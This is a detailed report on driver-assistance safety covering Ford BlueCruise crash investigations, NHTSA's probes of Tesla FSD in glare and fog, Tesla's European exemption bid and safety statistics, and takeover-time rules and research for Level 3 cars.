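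The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitors in new cars add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road behind it, and time their warnings to limit how long drivers look away. It also recommended a tighter speed tolerance for BlueCruise and that the system run only with emergency braking switched on. Ford let drivers turn the braking off, though neither driver in these crashes had done so. Ford said it would consider the recommendations seriously.

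AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that the NTSB believes even the newest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented these crashes. NHTSA has also been investigating possible defects, and in January 2025 it moved to an engineering analysis of 129,222 Fords. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes* describes this as a necessary step before any recall.

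### Stricter monitors

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, already has better rules for driver monitoring. It gives its top ratings only to cars that track the driver's eyes, and its requirements address most of what went wrong in these crashes.

| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warns after 5 seconds | Warns after 3 seconds |
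| Repeated short looks away | Ignores them | Detects 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Misses it | Detects it |

The NTSB calculates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Most of his first long look away came before that window, so the recorded total within it is probably closer to 10 to 13 seconds. Either total reaches Euro NCAP's limit, and he would probably have received another warning unless he had watched the road for 2 full seconds between glances away. Under the 3-second rule, both warnings he received would also have come sooner.

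The European rule also has a gap. Read literally, it would let a driver look away in short spells totaling nearly 10 seconds, watch the road for 2 seconds, and start again. But a driver is much more likely to notice a stopped car in 2 seconds than in 0.2.

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, has published its own test procedure. Its testers check the accuracy of eye and head tracking, hold a phone-sized object, and try to fool hands-on checks with methods such as hanging a weight on the steering wheel. Both IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, although they disagreed about some vehicles, so the two fatal crashes involved one of the better driver monitors on the American market. Other cars have relied entirely on steering force to judge attention, which does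 not show where the driver is looking.

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement, and the NTSB has asked NHTSA to create one. The NTSB bases its argument on research into drivers' glances and on crashes like these two. It cites no study comparing crash rates between cars with strict and lenient monitors, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

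The NTSB also repeated its request that all new cars have built-in alcohol detection that can prevent or limit driving. Congress had set a November 2024 deadline for a rule on such technology, and the government missed it.

### Whether Level 2 reduces crashes

Ford says that BlueCruise "is safer than driving unassisted" as long as drivers pay attention. Jacobs reports that the company supported this claim by citing more than half a billion miles of use. By autumn 2026 the hands-free total had reached one billion miles, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

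Mileage alone cannot show how safe hands-free driving is. Hands-free miles are all driven on highways with ramps and no crossing traffic, so they poorly represent driving in general, and calculating a crash rate also requires a reliable count of crashes. Assuming an attentive driver is also a problem, because the doubt about Level 2 systems is whether drivers keep paying attention while using them.

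*Convenience or Safety System?*, a 2024 IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino, is the best comparison that the NTSB cites. It compared 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs with Level 2 systems to the same or similar vehicles with only crash avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, the study did not find a lower crash rate for the cars with Level 2. IIHS concluded that these systems were mainly a convenience.

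Those cars are old, come from two makers and had systems that required hands on the wheel. The study also grouped cars by whether Level 2 was available, so owners who seldom switched it on would have diluted any effect, good or bad. The study is decent evidence against a large benefit from early systems, but it provides little evidence about BlueCruise. Emergency braking and collision warnings have a much stronger record, and buyers can get both without automated steering.

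Newer research on drivers' behaviour gives some reason for concern. A 2025 study cited by the NTSB found that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a maker's later system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its earlier one. In a survey of owners of three makes, between 12% and 52% of each make's owners were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving. These studies measured attention and attitudes, though. A system that makes drivers less attentive could still prevent enough mistakes to make driving safer overall, but nobody can tell whether it does without good crash data.

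### Why crash reports cannot rank the makers

Since July 2021, a NHTSA order has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. The order covers a crash if it kills someone, puts someone in hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a vehicle being towed or involves a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Carmakers have to report a crash only once they learn of it.

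Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. Both cars could send data to Ford wirelessly, but Ford had not set up its data collection programmes to report airbag deployments.

By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. The next two carmakers had filed 99 and 60, and Ford had filed 35. These counts do not by themselves show that Tesla's systems are far more dangerous, because the companies learn about crashes in different ways. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data that its cars transmitted. Ford listed transmitted data as the source for only two of its reports, and according to the description in one of those, the driver had told the company.

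The difference in sales of Level 2 cars is unlikely to explain the gap. Among 2023 models from nine large carmakers other than Tesla, 54% had the lane-centring feature that Level 2 requires. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

The reports also lack the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, because makers do not have to disclose how many miles people drive with the systems on. The NTSB asked for this disclosure in 2017 without success. The crash counts therefore cannot show whether Tesla's systems are worse than Ford's. Redactions hide further details. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raised this problem when three more deadly crashes involving Tesla's Level 2 systems appeared in the federal filings.

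Even when a company reports a crash, the car may not have stored the data investigators need. US rules for crash recorders cover basics such as speed and braking but do not require data about automation. Ford recorded some voluntarily, but the main BlueCruise recorder in the San Antonio car saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, although police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. In Philadelphia, the same type of recorder worked but kept only 2 seconds of data from before the impact, too little to show when the car in front had swerved out of the way.

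The European Union requires recorders in new cars to store the status of safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA had planned to propose adding automation data to the American rules, but dropped the plan in 2025. Investigators could read the BlueCruise data from these two crashes only because Ford decrypted it. According to the NTSB, neither its investigators nor the local police could have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help.

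## Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised): detecting poor visibility and keeping drivers attentive

Ford restricts BlueCruise's hands-free mode to mapped highways. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also a Level 2 system, but it works on city streets too, where it turns at junctions, stops at traffic lights and drives through roundabouts. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, describes the core of FSD as a neural network that has learned to imitate good human driving. Eight cameras supply the images. The driver decides on which roads and in what weather to use FSD.

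Tesla relies on two safeguards for situations the network cannot handle, and NHTSA has questioned both. Degradation detection software should warn the driver when the cameras cannot see well enough. The driver monitoring system should ensure that the driver is ready to respond to that warning or has already spotted the problem.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023 and blocked a lane, according to state police quoted by KQED. Johna Story, 71, got out of her car to help direct traffic, and a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged hit her at high speed and killed her. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* attributes the earlier collision to blinding sun glare and calls Story's death the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Her daughter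 sued Tesla and the driver, and the case has settled on undisclosed terms.

Tesla filed its federal report of the crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to degradation detection the next day. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) announced an audit of numerous reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes.

In October 2024, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.41 million cars. It cited four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including Story's. When the evaluation closed on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, and the number of deaths was still one.

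NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

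Tesla judged that the updated detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes, but not the other six. It also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, so there may have been more than nine.

The same day, NHTSA opened engineering analysis EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and both the original and the updated software. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents. Like its engineering analysis of BlueCruise, EA26002 could lead to a recall but is not a finding of a defect. The nine crashes show the same failure recurring in conditions that most drivers meet every year, but they do not establish a crash rate.

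### Why poor visibility is hard to detect from images

When a camera faces a low sun, part of its image becomes a bright patch without detail, but the network still produces a path from that image. It may treat the patch as empty road unless engineers have trained it to distinguish an empty area from an obscured one. Fog and dust lower the contrast gradually, so there is no obvious point at which the image becomes unusable.

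A second type of sensor can reveal when the cameras' view is poor. Radar passes through fog and dust much better than visible light does, so if the radar registers a car 80 metres ahead and the cameras register none, the cameras may be impaired. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced degradation detection as part of that change. Without radar, the software has to judge the cameras largely from their own images, and extra forward-facing cameras are exposed to the same sun glare. Radar would not have solved everything, because it has trouble with stationary vehicles, as Ford's engineers found.

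Tesla gave NHTSA several documents, including one entitled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 sets of questions, calls this document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and demands the emails, test records and technical reports behind it. The title is suggestive, but it is not enough to establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

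In its letter, NHTSA treats Tesla's system for detecting degraded visibility as a trained classifier with a threshold, like the monitor in the invented example of 1,000 robot jobs. The agency asks how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train it, where Tesla set the threshold, and how many false alarms and missed failures resulted. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real problems.

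In 2024 Tesla also softened its "FSD Degraded" alert, changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. A silent yellow message does little to alert a driver who is looking elsewhere, though frequent false alarms could have been a good reason for the change. NHTSA has asked for the evidence behind the decision.

In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates degradation from glare. The name suggests that the network works from the sensor's raw light readings, before ordinary image processing discards some of the detail. That could plausibly make a car visible against a washed-out patch of sky, but not in thick fog or dust, where too little light from the car reaches the lens. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the feature or on which cars. Tesla executives have since said that the company changed the cameras on older vehicles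 to address the problem, according to Transport Topics.

### Warnings that come too late

Even a correct warning doesn't help if it comes after visibility is lost. If a car is travelling at 70 mph and fog hides a stopped vehicle until it is 60 metres away, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 47 of those metres before braking. With hard braking (7 m/s²) over the remaining 13 metres, the car still hits the vehicle at about 63 mph. Stopping in time would take about 117 metres, and a driver who has been looking away would probably need more.

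Handing over control in fog also does not provide a better view, because the driver is looking into the same fog. The car has to warn the driver while visibility is still falling, or slow down without waiting for the driver. In glare, a person can lower a visor or shade their eyes. But people had already crashed in the glare at Rimrock before the Model Y arrived, so human eyesight is not a dependable backup in glare either.

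NHTSA asked Tesla to break this delay into its parts: how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. It also asked whether the car brakes or slows before handing over control. The answers would show whether drivers ever have enough time to take over.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes, the driver alerts, the false alarms and the radar document. The analysis was still open in October, and NHTSA had not sought a recall over the visibility problem.

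### What Tesla tells drivers

FSD leaves drivers to decide which conditions to use it in, and NHTSA suspected from the start that some drivers did not know this. Tesla's manuals require drivers to pay constant attention, but its public messages have often given a different impression.

In May 2024 NHTSA emailed Tesla about posts the company had shared on social media, and later attached the email to its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). One post described a man who used FSD to travel 13 miles to hospital during a heart attack. Another showed a long drive home from a sporting event, and a commenter under the original video predicted that more drinkers would get home safely. NHTSA wrote that such posts might encourage people to see FSD as a chauffeur, and asked Tesla to make its messages consistent with its own instructions.

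The disagreement continued when Topka (2025), writing as head of NHTSA's defects office, questioned a function that would recommend FSD to drivers who appeared drowsy. Drowsy drivers might be unable to supervise FSD, although they may well drive worse without it than with it.

The July 2026 letter lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. The best known is from December 2025, when a user asked whether he could text while using a new version and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state. Drivers would also have little reason to switch FSD off in fog if they believed two other posts, in which Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions" and Tesla wrote that it can drive in whiteouts.

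NHTSA has asked about these statements but has not ruled on them. No published evidence links any of the nine crashes to a particular post. However, the agency thinks the drivers may not have realised that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

### Monitoring the driver

Tesla monitors drivers with a cabin camera and a sensor that measures turning force on the steering wheel. The camera does much the same job as Ford's. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives escalating warnings, ending with an order to take over immediately. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop.

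Until this year, many Teslas in China did not use the cabin camera to monitor drivers. In August 2026, China's market regulator announced a recall of 2.74 million Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the country between March 2019 and December 2025. *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y cars* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that the regulator had concluded that force on the steering wheel cannot establish whether a driver is watching the road. Tesla is adding camera monitoring to the existing wheel sensing through a free software update. In 2021, when the authorities were worried about the data that cars collect, Tesla said that the cabin cameras in its Chinese cars were inactive.

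The update should help, but some drivers have defeated cameras too, and an earlier American recall is another reason for caution. In December 2023 Tesla updated about 2.03 million cars to improve supervision of Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. Four months later NHTSA began checking whether the remedy was adequate, because cars that already had it were still crashing.

### Fairfield: a driver who said he was asleep

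Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car at freeway speed. The highway patrol was there investigating an earlier fatal crash. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that two officers inside the patrol car suffered serious injuries and two standing behind it ran clear. The Tesla's driver, a 22-year-old who was not drunk, told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports the patrol's reply that technology does not relieve drivers of their responsibility.

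Investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was active. Digital Trends (2026) notes that the main evidence is the driver's statement and that the car's logs could show whether it is correct. Such logs can show that first impressions were wrong. In a different case, Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that the driver had overridden the system.

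If the Fairfield driver's account is true, the driving software did not respond adequately to a closed road, and the monitor did not wake the driver or stop the car in time. If FSD was off, the crash is an ordinary case of someone falling asleep at the wheel. Either way, the crash is not evidence about fog or glare, since nobody has established that the cameras' view was impaired.

In August 2025, a US jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, and the driver responsible for the rest. Autopilot was on, and the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The verdict made Tesla liable for about $243 million. A federal judge upheld it in February 2026, the latest ruling in Digital Trends' chronology, which runs to October. The verdict shows that a driver's negligence may not be a complete defence for the manufacturer,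 but it does not establish that FSD is defective, because Autopilot is a different product.

### Tesla's case for exemptions in Europe

UN Regulation 171 sets Europe's rules for driver assistance at Level 2. Tesla argues that it suits software written as rules and not a network that continually chooses the most promising path, and that some of its restrictions prevent FSD from making safe manoeuvres. European law allows exemptions for new technology, under the Article 39 of the dossier's title, if the maker can demonstrate at least equivalent safety. Tesla asked for five:

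- to let FSD start manoeuvres by itself on highways without asking for hands on the wheel, as long as the camera can monitor the driver
- to do the same on other roads
- to let FSD start a manoeuvre even if the monitor has just found the driver inattentive
- to corner harder than the rule allows
- to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases, to match surrounding traffic.

The exemption concerning inattentive drivers is the hardest to reconcile with Level 2, because it allows the car to begin a lane change when nobody may be checking it. Tesla responds that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning, but that is still nearly 13 million. The percentage also depends on how much inattention the monitor catches, and Ford's monitor rated both drivers as attentive just before they crashed.

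For safety overall, Tesla compares FSD with manually driven Teslas in North America. The table gives the reduction in major collisions with FSD.

| Road type | Compared with manual Teslas using active safety features | Compared with manual Teslas without them |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial roads | 69% | 90% |
| Urban collector roads | 50% | 74% |
| Local streets | 40% | 71% |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking, so the first comparison is fairer. On arterial roads, changing only the comparison group raises FSD's advantage from about three times to ten. Tesla also reports 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight European countries without a collision attributable to FSD. Tesla's own test drivers were at the wheel, and by a standard statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to one such collision per 264,000 miles. In 230,000 staged encounters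 with features such as crossings and roundabouts, FSD passed more than 99% and had no safety-critical event. At roundabouts it passed 98.9%, or roughly 77 failures in 6,974 tests.

### Do the figures show that FSD is safer?

Tesla has made bolder claims to investors and the public, including that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a human. In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) draws on a Reuters investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy, published in May.

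Its clearest objection is that Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, even though federal data on airbag crashes was available. Many crashes that lead to a tow are too mild to set off an airbag, so this inflates the human crash rate. Tesla also compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older and has fewer safety features.

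The European dossier largely avoids both problems because it compares Teslas with other Teslas and counts the same kinds of collision in each group, but other objections still apply.

Differences in driving conditions could bias Tesla's safety comparison. The dossier separates four classes of road but, as Tesla admits, does not adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or difficult layouts. Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and cars crash once per million miles in easy conditions and five times per million in hard ones. If 90% of FSD miles are easy but manual miles are split evenly, the crash rates would be 1.4 per million miles with FSD and 3.0 without it. FSD would appear 53% safer only because drivers switched it off when driving got difficult. These numbers are invented and the real bias may be far smaller, but Tesla's figures cannot rule it out.

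People who pay $99 a month for FSD may also drive more carefully than other Tesla owners, or less carefully. The dossier does not list this among the factors it leaves uncontrolled. Comparing the same people with FSD on and off, in similar conditions, would be much more convincing.

Tesla openly includes the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for FSD's low collision rate. Including the driver's contribution is reasonable when judging whether a supervised system should be on the road. However, the low rate is not evidence that FSD would be safe with an inattentive driver, because every crash that an alert driver prevents lowers the rate.

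Failed takeovers can also make FSD's safety record look better. According to the letter, Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas federal reporting uses 30 seconds. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes over eight seconds before hitting something, Tesla's method would count the crash as manual. But a longer window also includes crashes caused by mistakes that the driver made alone. NHTSA uses 15 seconds in its visibility analysis, so it would be sensible to publish results for several windows.

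The senators also point out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. This matters a lot when Tesla compares its own data with police records, but less when it compares two groups of Teslas that lose data in the same way.

Tesla's figures are decent evidence that FSD with ordinary supervision is not dramatically more dangerous than driving a modern Tesla by hand. They may also reflect a real benefit of uncertain size. They are almost no help in assessing the problem in EA26002, because they do not separate driving in fog or glare from driving in clear weather, and a system with a good average can still have a serious weakness in rare conditions.

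### Europe's decision

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted FSD provisional approval on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing. In June the Dutch said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres there "without any relevant incidents", an average of only 600 kilometres per car. Eleven other EU countries have since recognised the approval, most recently Italy on 19 November, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026).

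Other governments have objected, mainly to speeding. Sweden's transport administration wanted Tesla to remove the function that lets drivers set FSD to exceed the speed limit. Tesla reached a compromise with Germany that lets FSD exceed the limit by at most 10%, down from as much as 50%. It also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany complained about the old name. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that France will not authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag says the French government has not publicly taken a position.

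The EU has postponed its discussion of FSD to 15 December, when the member states could vote (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. The 12 that already allow FSD represent 28.6%, and adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%. If the EU rejects the system, the Danish road authority expects the Dutch approval to lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it to end too.

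## Level 3 cars: how control returns to the driver and how long that takes

In a Level 3 car, the driver may be watching a film when something goes wrong, so the car has to get the driver's attention and keep driving safely until the driver is ready. In a Level 2 car, such as a Tesla running FSD, the driver should already be watching the road.

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is the best-known Level 3 system. Germany approved it in December 2021 for the S-Class and EQS saloons. It could drive in dense motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and a later version could reach 95 km/h in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. Besides cameras, radar and lidar, the car had microphones to detect sirens and a wetness sensor in the wheel arch, because emergency vehicles and wet roads were among the conditions that triggered a return of control to the driver. The steering and brakes had backups so that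 a single fault would not disable them while the driver was looking elsewhere.

When Drive Pilot reached one of its limits, it issued a takeover request. The driver then had ten seconds to resume driving, according to Liang's (2026) Delft doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*. If the driver didn't respond, the car braked to a stop with its hazard lights on and called for help.

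### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Ten seconds is also the minimum in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the rules for approving such systems. It covers "automated lane keeping systems" on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which rose to 130 km/h in January 2023. Cars that exceed 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

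The car must first check that a driver is available to take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. None of these signs requires the driver to look at the road. If the signs stop, the car warns the driver immediately, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

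The request itself follows a set order:

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, switches off films and games on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds one that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not resumed |
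| Until the car stops | Brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², with the hazard lights on |

If a manufacturer used every allowance, about 55 seconds could pass between a driver's last sign of wakefulness and the start of the automatic stop (30 without another sign, 15 for the warning and 10 for the takeover request). This delay, which would be alarming at Level 2, is tolerable at Level 3 only because the car must handle the traffic by itself throughout.

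The driver can take over by steering firmly, by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by using an off switch designed to prevent accidental presses. Just touching the wheel is not enough. During a takeover request, holding the wheel also counts if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. It can confirm this if the driver looks mainly at the road ahead, checks the mirrors, or moves their head in a way that fits driving. The car is checking where the driver is looking, and a camera can get that wrong, as Ford's monitor did when it mistook looking at a phone for looking at the road.

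Once the driver has resumed control, emergency braking stays on, but the car must not automatically switch to a lesser form of continuous steering assistance or cruise control. Otherwise the driver might believe they had full control while the car was still partly steering or controlling its speed.

### Emergencies and known events

If a car pulls out 20 metres ahead, there is no time to give the driver a ten-second warning. The automated car must act by itself whenever a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid it. It brakes as hard as necessary, or swerves if that is at least as safe, and then continues driving. If the driver tries to switch off automated driving, the car may delay this until the danger has passed.

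A severe failure is the other exception. If the car loses its power supply or its brakes fail, for example, it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately.

These duties are a large part of the difference between a Level 3 car and the Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. At motorway speeds, Ford's cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles, so the driver had to watch for them. A car approved under Regulation 157 must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates. The takeover request is meant for situations such as a motorway exit, roadworks or worsening weather, in which the car can still drive safely for a while.

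For an event that the car knows about in advance, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver never responds. The distances follow from the ten seconds and the normal braking limit of 4 m/s²:

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
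| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The car may slow down during the ten seconds, which would shorten these distances. A map can easily show an exit half a kilometre ahead, but sensors rarely detect anything reliably at that distance. A fast car that detects unexpected roadworks may therefore reach them before the ten seconds are over, so it has to slow down or stop without the driver's help.

The car should stop in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, or otherwise in its own lane. Both options carry risk, and a badly chosen manoeuvre can add to the harm, as happened with a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco in 2023.

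### From hearing the signal to understanding the road

The driver has to notice the signal, look up, put down whatever they are holding, move their hands and feet to the controls, understand the scene and act. These stages overlap, and drivers often act before they understand much of the scene.

UDV's *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)* measured several of them. UDV, the accident research organisation of the German insurers, put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a static driving simulator and gave them takeover situations and distracting tasks of varying complexity. After a highly distracting drive, 90% had completed the first three steps below within the times shown. UDV used glances at the mirror and speedometer as a sign that drivers understood the traffic around them.

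| Step | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3 to 4 |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 |
| Automation switched off | 7 to 8 |
| First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12 to 15 |

Most of these drivers would have satisfied a ten-second rule several seconds before they checked what was behind them. That delay matters much more if they have to change lanes than if they only have to continue along an empty one. The mirror glance is only an indicator of awareness, because a driver can understand the road ahead without it, or look in the mirror and take in nothing.

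The glances came up to 5 seconds later than those of people who had been driving manually in the same situation. Some drivers crashed or nearly crashed after taking over, but about as many did when driving manually throughout. UDV suggested keeping emergency braking available after the hand-over, as the UN regulation requires. It also found that drivers lost time putting down phones and tablets, so switching off the car's own screen solves only part of the problem.

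Takeover time and takeover quality are separate measurements. Takeover time runs from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count it from when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) counts it from the first conscious input, typically when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. The choice of definition can change the measured time for the same takeover by a second or more.

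Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by how hard the driver brakes and steers afterward, how steadily the car stays in its lane, and how close it comes to a collision. A quick takeover can be a bad one, because drivers with very little time tend to overreact. Schwarz cites data suggesting that a driver taking over from a highly automated car may need about 15 seconds to resume control and as long as 40 seconds to fully stabilize the car.

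In a simulator experiment for her thesis, Liang found that takeover time and takeover quality also had different predictors. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings looked up and pressed the takeover button sooner. How well drivers drove after taking over depended more on their spare capacity, meaning how far their ability exceeded the demands of the situation. An alarm that speeds up the first reaction may therefore do little to improve the driving that follows.

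### Takeovers without urgency

Most early experiments put an obstacle a few seconds ahead of the car and measured how fast drivers reacted. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, instead studied takeovers with no deadline. These would be common in ordinary use, for instance when a car is about to leave the motorway.

The 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, drove a simulated motorway at 70 mph. They monitored the automation on one run and read *National Geographic* on another. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a symbol prompted them to resume control or hand it back, so each run included about a dozen takeovers. The experimenters told them to comply only when they felt it was safe.

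| Before the request | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.98 s | 4.57 s | 25.75 s |
| Reading | 3.18 s | 6.06 s | 20.99 s |

These figures come from Eriksson's thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* and are the source of the often-quoted range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median, partly because drivers had to put the magazine down, but the longest time came from a driver who had nothing to read.

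The participant who took 25.7 seconds chose that pace and could perhaps have responded much faster in an emergency. But the experiment probably made taking over easier than it would be in a real Level 3 car. Participants received a request at least every 45 seconds, so they had little chance to become absorbed in the magazine or doze off, and none of them was over 52.

Eriksson and Stanton warned against using times from emergency experiments for routine hand-overs. According to Claims Journal's (2017) summary of their argument, a driver given only 7 seconds might swerve or brake harshly. That can be justified to avoid a crash, but it needlessly endangers other drivers when the car is only approaching an exit.

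### Why the mean is the wrong design figure

The largest collection of results is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 520 cases from 129 studies. Liang and colleagues report that its average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The mean time for each case ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and times for individual drivers would have varied even more.

Takeover times have a long tail. Most people respond fairly quickly, but a few take several times as long, so a designer who read only the average might overestimate how generous five seconds is. If the drivers who were reading in Eriksson and Stanton's study had been given exactly their median time, half of the takeovers would have come too late. The mean is usually somewhat higher than the median in this kind of distribution, but allowing only the mean time would still be too short for a large share of drivers, including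 those who need the most time.

The average takeover time also depends on the deadline the experimenter sets. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take longer when they are given more time. An experiment with a seven-second deadline will tend to produce times within seven seconds, which can make the deadline look adequate.

Reaction time also depends on who is driving. Across 1,143 takeovers in tests of automated cars in California, each manufacturer's mean reaction time was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Google's professional test drivers averaged 0.84 seconds. These drivers were at work and expected the software to fail, so their reaction times are almost useless for predicting how quickly a car owner watching a film would take over.

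Eriksson and Stanton recommended that designers accommodate the range of takeover times from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as they commonly do for seats and controls. This is much better than using the mean, but it still doesn't give the slowest 5% enough time. If a fleet of cars issued a million requests a year, drivers would respond too late to 50,000 of them. No practical time budget would reduce that number to zero, since a driver can faint or fall asleep, so a Level 3 car has to be able to stop safely without the driver.

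### Calculating a time budget

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give the driver to take back control. The suggested times in their examples range from 5 to 15 seconds. Experiments most often use seven seconds, although an early study that did so found that drivers still had a poor understanding of the situation.

These suggestions are limited evidence of how much time drivers need, because in eight of the eleven examples the researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tested, or a longer one. Finding that 7 seconds is better than 4, for example, does not show that 7 is enough. In one of the few studies that tested a wide range, from 3 to 60 seconds, the researchers recommended 10.

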